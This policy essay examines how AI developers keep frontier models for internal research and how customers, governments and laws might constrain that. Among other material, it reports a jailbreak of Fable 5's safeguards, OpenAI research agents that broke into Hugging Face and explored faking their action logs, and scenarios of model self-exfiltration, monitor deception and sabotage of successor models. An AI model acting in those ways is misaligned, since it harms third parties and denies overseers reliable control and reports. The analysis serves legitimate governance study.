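| Businesses using Claude Security | The results of Mythos 5.2 scans | Access to the product |
| Security teams | Mythos 5.2 for advanced cybersecurity work | Anthropic's approval |
| Life scientists | Mythos 5.2 for advanced biology | Anthropic's approval |

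The difference between the versions depends heavily on the task. On a scientific research test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. For a cyberattack test, Anthropic published only the Mythos score, 76.3 per cent, because Fable's safeguards would interfere. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on the same test with its safeguards off, so an approved customer has a clear advantage even over someone with unrestricted use of Anthropic's next-best model.

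An application scheme is fairer than lobbying because a small firm can at least ask for access without knowing anyone at Anthropic. It also gives customers different things to bargain for. An ordinary business wants fewer interruptions, an approved security team wants to keep its approval, and an applicant wants to look trustworthy. The developer can satisfy one group without giving the others anything. Approved users would be the best-informed customers to demand independent tests of the developer's internal models, but they also have the most access to lose.

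### When the government closed access

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government export control order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To make sure it complied, the company disabled the models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

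Developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. If that included Mythos Preview, Glasswing partners could go back to a model nearly as strong as Mythos 5, while ordinary customers had to use Opus 4.8 or leave. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

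The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

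Amazon is a Glasswing partner, and its part in the affair shows that chosen partners don't always keep quiet about a developer's faults. Amazon may not have wanted the government to act, since it also lost sales of Fable 5. But it is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing capacity, so Anthropic could hardly punish it by dropping it from the programme. A small partner that found the same problem would have more reason to fear being dropped.

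On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, had to wait. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day. For part of June, access had depended more on nationality and government approval than on anything a customer could offer Anthropic.

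To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which affected customers who had taken no part in the talks.

The largest partners got a say in how future jailbreaks would be handled when Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Under the draft, severity depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale could prevent another sudden shutdown, which would help every customer,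 but the companies drafting it also compete with some of those customers.

The order came closer to restricting internal use than any customer had, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But as Anthropic described it, American employees could lawfully keep using the models for research while paying customers had no access. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. Because the promise concerns testing before a release, it would not clearly apply to a model Anthropic meant to keep for its own researchers.

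## Scenarios in which outside leverage disappears

Several published scenarios describe how a developer could stop needing the outsiders who now have some influence over it. In the most detailed one, customers lose any say over the company's research while still buying its products in huge numbers. The main scenarios date from 2025, so events since then provide a partial test.

### OpenBrain and its unreleased agents

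*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

OpenBrain starts with a lead of three to nine months over its rivals and concentrates on models that speed up AI research. The last column of the table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its methods than it would without AI. In the story, about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from more computing power.

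| Date in the story | Best internal model | Best model OpenBrain sells | Speed of improvement in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

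At first, competition works in customers' favor. In early 2026, several rival products, one of them an open-weight model, match or beat the one OpenBrain sells, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which its researchers have already been using.

In the AI 2027 scenario, customers lose their influence over OpenBrain in January 2027. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain cites such dangers when it decides not to release the model, but its real reason is that it wants to focus on research. Apart from Chinese spies, only the team involved, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen US officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Customers keep buying Agent-1 and can't object to how OpenBrain uses Agent-2 because they don't know about it.

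The US government could still stop OpenBrain, and the company shows officials Agent-2 in February partly for that reason. The officials are most interested in using it for cyberwarfare. The president decides against nationalising the company for now and only adds security requirements to its defence contract. China then steals the model, which makes the White House more anxious to stay ahead. Britain is in a weaker position. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute only before external deployment, so the British government is still uninformed in May. The White House does not give Britain and other close allies useful information and limited access to Agent-3 until August.

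By July, other American developers see that they can't keep up and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the president is on OpenBrain's side. When they release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper and far better than anything else on sale. Competition again gets customers a better product, though this time the company keeps its best model to itself. OpenBrain continues its research even though 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of the company and only 25 per cent approve.

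Control of computing capacity doesn't restrain the company either. In August the White House draws up a plan to take data centres from the trailing developers, if necessary, and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

By September in the scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary progress in methods every week. If that continued for two months, a customer using a two-month-old model would be more than eight years of ordinary progress behind. The pace may not last that long, because OpenBrain is expected to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon, but at such speeds even a short release lag would leave customers far behind.

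### Keeping the speed-up secret

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain tells the president what it is doing. A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum calls it somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass people in almost every field.

A company could have several reasons for secrecy. Rivals might race harder if they knew how well it was doing, and a foreign state might try to steal the model. Its own government might slow it down or nationalise it, especially if the public panicked about lost jobs or a catastrophe. Or the government might want the model for national security and insist on secrecy. The company would also have less interest in selling its best model to millions of people when the model could be doing research instead.

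The essay considers private finance as the source of the money. It uses the cost of training models to estimate a very wide range, $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of this size before. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon gas project about $54 billion, and OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models, give limited access to an industry that pays very well for intellectual work, such as quantitative finance, or compete in that industry itself. Most customers would still be funding the company's research without knowing how far it had got.

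The essay lists five objections to its scenario. Training a powerful model might require data from many customers. Foreign spies would probably find out anyway, so secrecy would be less worthwhile. Hundreds of employees might know enough to leak the news. The data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. Investors also like to see a growing number of users. The essay treats all five objections as reasonable but none as decisive. For example, if AI did most of the research, the company would need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could speak out.

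The author also expects progress that looks smooth inside the company to look sudden from outside. If a developer kept releasing models at the same intervals while its research accelerated, each release would be a bigger jump than the last. Outsiders might notice these jumps, but the explosion might last only a few months, leaving them little time to respond.

### Power that outsiders can't check

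Stix and colleagues explain that even attentive outsiders might get no warning. New data centres and large chip orders have been useful signs that a developer expects to make progress, but a company that finds better methods can speed up on the computers it already has.

Their example starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's result with a third of the computing power. Suppose AI researchers raise this to nine times. The time t, in years, that the company then needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by:

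9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

A developer that doubled its rate of progress without buying more chips would make a year's progress, at its old pace, every six months. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though more computing power may have contributed to that speed-up. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic gave METR access.

Stix and colleagues then consider a company with a very large AI workforce. It could outcompete firms that rely on people in almost any industry and make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them. Employees, who can now threaten to strike or leave, would also lose leverage, because the company would need few of them and could train its AI systems not to strike. A small group with exclusive access to the AI workforce might even use it to seize power, as Davidson and colleagues also warn.

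Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it if governments came to rely on a company's models for important military and political decisions. In Emerson's terms, outsiders would lose leverage as the company came to depend on them less, and their growing dependence on the company would give it more power. Stix and colleagues offer this as an illustration of what could happen without rules on internal deployment, not as evidence that the process has begun.

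### What the scenarios assume

These accounts differ in how much the government knows, but they mostly share four conditions. The company speeds up its research mainly from inside, its money lasts long enough, rivals don't catch up, and neither suppliers nor governments step in to stop it. By December 2026, the conditions about research and money were closer to being met than the other two.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress had so far run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. A few months later, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a plan instead of predicting events. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the US and Chinese governments act, compared with the end of 2027 in the older scenario.

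METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that at least one developer has since caught up with part of the story. If progress there doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR roughly estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times. If methods account for half of ordinary progress, as in the story, and computing power grew as usual, methods must have improved about 2.6 times as fast:

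0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8

OpenBrain's figure is 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 in January 2027, so Anthropic was roughly on schedule in October 2026, although METR's range was wide and its baseline was a period when AI was already giving researchers some help. FutureSearch's forecasters had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow things down, but looking back after a year, FutureSearch (2026) found many of the story's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

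OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also reports early signs of recursive self-improvement and expects them to increase competitive pressure. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less evidence about how far automation will speed up AI progress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Without one, a government would have trouble acting on a threshold for it.

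Money is less of an obstacle than the scenarios assumed. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Without sales, Anthropic's cash couldn't cover its computing commitments indefinitely, but the decisive part of OpenBrain's story takes only nine months, from January to September 2027. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario in which businesses adopt AI slowly and private funding for huge training facilities dries up, but investors have so far kept funding them.

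Anthropic raised much of its money by selling shares to the public, and the disclosures this required make it hard to keep an intelligence explosion secret. A developer that relies on private investors, or on a parent company like Alphabet, would have to disclose less.

The scenarios differ most from actual events in how close rivals are. OpenBrain's American competitors fall further behind each month, whereas OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months in July 2026, and its author was unsure whether the lead would grow or shrink. A two-month lead can also become more valuable as research speeds up, so rivals that are close today may not be close next year.

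Having several developers at the frontier makes it less likely that one company will gain power nobody else can match. It does less to preserve customers' leverage over research, because all the developers can keep their best models internal at the same time. Customers can threaten to switch to the best product on sale, as they do in *AI 2027*, but a developer can compete for them with a model weaker than the one its researchers use.

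Governments have intervened more forcefully than in the story, but mostly over models that outsiders could already use. The US imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. But the policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it. OpenAI did tell European regulators about the Hugging Face attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but only after its agents had broken in.

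The government has not taken over a leading developer either. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which checks former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, found growing involvement by national security agencies but no formal government project to build human-level AI. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Employees therefore still have a voice, which they lose in the scenarios. No cloud partner is known to have withdrawn computers from a developer over an internal model.

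### Whether a model can learn enough indoors

The scenarios may overestimate what a company can achieve without customers. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce a model that is better than people at everything. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A model that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its developer's tests, but much of this ability wouldn't carry over to the outside world.

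Reed observes that models get good at what they can practise. They are good at programming partly because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself, while the text available for most other jobs only describes the work. For example, Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Reed thinks most jobs are still in that position.

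One reply is that future models will learn far more from each example, but Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Another is that a developer could simulate the work. But a simulation needs a way to judge success, and automated graders make mistakes even in programming. Human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a coding test. In business or politics, some of the information doesn't exist until real people respond to a product or a candidate, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply it.

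Patel had earlier described how AI might progress through use. Copies of a model would do many different jobs, learn from each as a person does, and combine what they had learned. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and thinks it could happen even if algorithms stopped improving. Patel (2025) adds in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers were still training their models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel thinks this approach would make little sense if a model that learns like a person were close.

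If Reed and Patel are right, developers need outsiders for more than their money. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have far more power than they realise. A manufacturer could refuse to share its records of how its engineers find faults, or set conditions for sharing them. It would have this leverage even over a future model it could never buy, because the developer would need the records to train it.

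This is the best argument that a developer can't withdraw from the outside world altogether, but a much weaker argument that it must sell its best model. The developer could collect much of the experience from an older model working in thousands of offices and, as far as its customers allowed, use that experience to train a better model for its own staff. It would probably also learn more from the first thousand copies doing a job than from the next thousand, so it might need only a limited number of workplaces.

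A developer could also pay to collect training data itself. OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks. Reed suggests that developers might enter one industry after another and do the work themselves, which would give them the data without a deployer. Both approaches would take time and money, but a developer that had just raised more than $100 billion could afford to try.

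Above all, a model doesn't need to be good at everything to speed up AI research or be dangerous. Researchers inside the company can give it plenty of practice at AI research, and Reed accepts that programming is an exception to the shortage of data. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face's servers had become good at hacking, although OpenAI never meant to sell it. Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that a secret project would soon master medicine, war and business, but a much weaker reason to expect that customers could slow down the research itself.

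### What the data centres give away

A developer that no longer needed customers would still need many computers. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that companies could declare to governments, according to a summary of the *AI 2040* plan in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Satellites can photograph these data centres, and power companies know how much electricity they use. A leading developer would therefore find it very hard to hide that it had the means for an intelligence explosion.

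Outsiders would have trouble seeing that such a scenario had started. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 in June 2027 on 6 per cent of its computers and uses another 25 per cent for experiments. From outside, a data centre doing this looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The essay on secrecy suggests that somebody might notice that the company had more computing power than its public models could need. But that person would have to know how efficiently those models ran, and a company could sell small, cheap models while using most of its chips for research.

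The visibility of data centres therefore helps those who can inspect them or cut off their power more than it helps customers. A government could demand to know what the computers were doing, and a cloud partner could refuse to supply more, though it would lose the rent.

### Influence over products without influence over research

A completely secret intelligence explosion is less likely than a milder outcome, in which customers keep their leverage over the products they buy but lose it over the direction of research. Developers have promised too much money to suppliers, and have too many close rivals, to stop selling. But they can satisfy customers with products slightly behind their internal models, and the income from those products helps pay for research that customers can't see.

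Something like this was already happening in 2026, when Anthropic made several concessions to customers over Fable 5 while its own staff were using Model 2, which it had no plans to sell. The concessions were valuable to those customers but did not affect how much computing power Anthropic gave to automated research, what risks it accepted in training, or when it would slow down.

The arrangement could last a long time because neither side would have much reason to end it. The developer would earn enough to keep its computers running, and customers would get a better model every few months. A firm with records the developer badly needed might get more, such as a promise of outside testing before staff used a new model. But that would depend on the firm caring more about such terms than about price, and on its competitors not selling similar records without conditions.

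## Rules on internal use and on outside access

In December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States and Europe gave customers a right to use, inspect or object to a model that its developer kept internal. California required large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, and New York was about to do the same, but developers send the results to a state office in confidence. Competition law could force a developer to supply a model only in unusual circumstances. Several people have therefore proposed rules that would require developers to delay using a new model for research or to give outsiders access first.

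### What the statutes require

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. According to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

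Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments for internal models, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers must publish a report before they release a model, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes, so they don't have to publish a report on a model they never release.

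New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the New York State Senate says takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release like Project Glasswing would therefore probably require a public report, while early access for outside testers would not. The quarterly summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and a developer needs the state's agreement to send them less often. Anthropic's staff had access to models an average of two months before its customers, so a model could enter wide internal use and be replaced between two summaries.

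Developers must also report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours and state in each report whether the incident involved internal use. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

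Even if the act had been in force in July, it might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known case of an internal model harming an outsider. Nobody reported any injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The agents researched ways to fake the records of their actions, but OpenAI could have disputed whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are a tenth of the amounts in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalties also apply if a developer breaks its own framework, so a promise about internal use becomes enforceable once it is in the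 framework. This makes frameworks more useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little in them.

The amendment that reduced the penalties also changed the definition of a large developer, which had been based on computing power. The new definition, like California's, covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, could stay below that threshold however capable its internal models became. It would still have to report incidents if it trained a large enough model, but it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries on internal use. Developers without customers, which face the fewest outside checks, can therefore avoid the duty to assess internal use.

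Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If an audit covered a developer's own rules on internal models, the auditor could find out whether the developer was following them. Customers could benefit from such an audit even if they had no say in it.

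Customers can't sue under New York's act, because it creates no private right of action. If they learn of a critical safety incident, they can report it as members of the public, and the state office may choose to review the report.

The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment, so whether it applies is an open question. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds four readings of the act that would cover at least some internal systems. For example, the act covers developers who put an AI system into service in the EU, which could include doing so for their own use. It also covers foreign developers if people in the EU use the system's output, so it might apply to an American developer whose engineers in Paris use a model that runs in the United States.

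The main exception is for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo thinks this exception is narrow because the act distinguishes such research from work on a product. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks could qualify, but one that writes training code for the next Claude probably couldn't.

Apollo relies partly on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, under which a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts the system into service. But the recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research is such a process. The best answer is that research becomes essential to the next product when an internal model does most of it, so the developer's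 argument gets weaker as automation advances.

OpenAI's internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the attack on Hugging Face, which made the question more pressing. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the act. If the act applies to these models, developers of the most capable ones have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The act also entitles firms that build on a general-purpose model to technical information about that model, but not about a better one that the developer keeps for itself.

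### Whether competition law could compel a sale

American antitrust law lets even a monopolist choose most of its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with its smaller rival, then refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at the full public price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken the rival.

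The Court limited that exception in *Trinko* (2004), which concerned complaints that Verizon gave rivals poor access to its telephone network. The Court called *Aspen Skiing* a case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company had refused to sell its rival something it sold to the public, and had ended an arrangement it had entered voluntarily. Verizon had done neither, and shared its network only because regulation required it.

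A model that a developer has never sold is much more like Verizon's network than like a lift ticket. A customer couldn't point to earlier sales or a public price for a court to apply. The customer would have a better case if the developer had sold the model and then withdrawn it. Suppose the developer had sold it profitably for a year, then reserved it for its own coding tool and refused Cursor's offer to keep paying the full price. That would resemble *Aspen Skiing*, but the developer could reply that it needed the chips for research and so hadn't given up any profit. A federal appeals court accepted a similar defence in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). Microsoft had withdrawn access to programming interfaces that Novell wanted for its software, and Novell hadn't shown that Microsoft sacrificed short-term profits to harm it.

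European law is somewhat more favourable to a company seeking access. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a dominant rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, it has no objective justification, and the company can't do without what it asked for. The newspaper lost because it had alternatives, such as postal delivery.

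The court relaxed this test in the *Android Auto* case of February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its software for car screens, work with an app from the energy company Enel X for finding electric car chargers. The court held that access didn't have to be essential to the app's survival, because Google had developed the platform for other companies to use as well as itself. A dominant company could still refuse access if providing it was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security, and it could charge a reasonable fee for access.

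The stricter *Bronner* test would probably apply to a model that a developer built only for its own research. A customer would have to show that it couldn't compete without the model, which is hard to do while a rival sells something nearly as good. A customer that loses access has a better argument under *Android Auto* if the developer has already sold a model for others to build on. The outcome would be harder to predict if a developer kept its API open to everyone but reserved its newest model for its own products. A deployer could argue that the developer had opened the platform and was now refusing access to its best part, while the developer could argue that each model is a separate product.

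Any of these claims would probably fail at an earlier stage, because the customer must first show that the developer has monopoly power in the United States or a dominant position in Europe. Neither is easy to show with five or six developers near the frontier. A ruling can also take years. Enel X asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the court ruled. A customer that won could use a model on fair terms, but would gain no say in how the developer's own researchers used it.

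### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's chief executive made a more direct proposal on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on each new model that "advances the frontier".

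The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement before it can run without people. Amodei points out that the use of models in AI research ranges from mundane tasks that developers have long given to them, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor unaided. A waiting period makes it unnecessary to decide where in that range the danger begins.

During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that model's horizon would be more than nine-tenths as long as the newest model's after a 14-day wait, about two-thirds as long after 60 days, and a little over half as long after 90 days.

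The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

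Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considered very substantial in such a close race. But Lifland estimates, using his model, that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The model probably understates the effect somewhat, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime.

A waiting period would give evaluators and officials time to find problems before a model started work on its successor. It wouldn't give customers any new power, because the developer could leave the model unsold until the period ended and then use it internally. It also wouldn't restrict everything a model does internally, because the developer would presumably still run tests during the period, like the one in which OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face.

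Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable". If the threshold were 5 points above the previous model on Anthropic's index, a developer could take three steps, each as small as Model 2's lead over a public model, and gain almost 5 points without ever waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but it would still need tests that reliably measured the difference.

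### Evaluators and the power to stop

Amodei would also require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and check whether its safeguards are adequate and work as the company claims. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry.

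Evaluators could see things that no customer can, including which model a developer's researchers are using and what it does in a training run. Legally requiring developers to admit evaluators would also ease METR's worry that investigators might not be invited back after a harsh report.

Access doesn't let evaluators stop a model's release or use, so Amodei would let the government block the commercial release and the internal training or use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. No customer has had this power. Officials would have to follow a clear procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputes are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks of a frontier model well. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research than block models that reach certain levels of ability. Such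 a limit might be easier to enforce, because officials can count and inspect data centres more easily than they can measure a model's danger.

Amodei also argues that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability matters for internal models because someone harmed by one could sue without ever having been a customer. But victims can usually sue only after the harm, and they have to find out who caused it. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is not enough by itself.

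### Release as the price of research

Patel wants to add a condition to Amodei's waiting period. A developer could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The developer wouldn't have to release every model, and could take as long as it liked to add safeguards before release.

Patel hopes this would let the world find faults in a model before the next one existed, alert governments and the public to what AI could do, and keep one company from having abilities that nobody else could use. Brinton had proposed a simpler version a week earlier, under which developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. It has no waiting period, so developers could start using a model for research the day it went on sale. Brinton admits the rule wouldn't slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it is clear and would do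 little damage to developers' revenue.

Anthropic's history with Mythos shows how much the rules differ. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. The table applies each rule to those dates, counting any waiting period from February 24 unless the rule depends on a release. Patel also treats Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos.

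| Rule | When Anthropic could first use the model for frontier research |
|---|---|
| No rule | February 24 |
| 14-day wait | March 10 |
| 60-day wait | April 25 |
| 90-day wait | May 25 |
| Public release first (Brinton) | June 9 |
| 90 days of public use first (Patel) | September 7 |

Anthropic would probably have launched Fable 5 sooner if its research had depended on the launch, so the last two dates overstate the delay. They still show how a developer's incentives would change. At present, a developer that withholds its best model may lose some sales, but it can still use the model to get ahead. Under either release rule, withholding the model would also slow the developer's research, so the more useful the model was for research, the stronger the reason to release it.

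The rules would not give customers much more leverage, because the 90 days would run while the model was offered to the public, even if nobody bought it. Governments would gain more leverage. In June, a US order kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. If Patel's 90-day period had paused during that time, Anthropic could not have used the model for frontier research until September 26. An official who could suspend a product could therefore also delay the research that depended on it.

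The same pressure could also lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards so that the rule's time period begins sooner and it can start its research. Under present rules, it would have waited. Patel assumes that developers will take the time to make models safe, but under the rule, taking that time delays their research. Independent testing before release, with government power to block a release, would be a better protection than relying on developers to wait.

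### Are the problems of release a subset?

Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is even less fit to build its successor, because the developer must solve every problem that blocks release, and others too, before it can trust the model with that research. For example, if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

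If R is the set of problems to solve before release and I the set to solve before internal research, Patel's claim is that every member of R is also in I:

R ⊆ I

A developer can have a good reason not to sell a model to everyone that doesn't apply to internal use. Misuse by hostile users is one such reason. Even if a model is completely honest and always follows its developer's wishes as well as it can, a terrorist could deceive it by asking the same questions as a vaccine researcher. Internal use doesn't carry this risk if the terrorist isn't among the developer's staff.

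The number of people who can try also matters. If each attempt to trick a model has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one in a million attempts to misuse a model succeeds. The chance of at least one success would be about 0.1 per cent with a thousand attempts by rogue employees and 63 per cent with a million attempts by the public. A small group of leaders who planned to seize power might still be more dangerous than any customer. But a developer can limit what its staff do, keep complete records and dismiss people, and these measures work less well on millions of strangers.

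Hidden misalignment is different, because a model with aims of its own can cause harm whether it is used inside the company or outside. It might have better opportunities inside, where it could reach training data, security systems and the code for its successor. The same formula applies, so if one agent in a million would sabotage a training run, a developer that ran millions of agents should expect some sabotage, however trustworthy its employees were.

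| Problem | Matters for public release | Matters for internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers misusing the model | Yes | Much less |
| Rivals copying the model through its outputs | Yes | No |
| Users harmed by flattery or bad advice | Yes | Less |
| Hidden aims and deceiving monitors | Yes | Yes, with more access to important systems |
| Sabotage of the next model | No | Yes |
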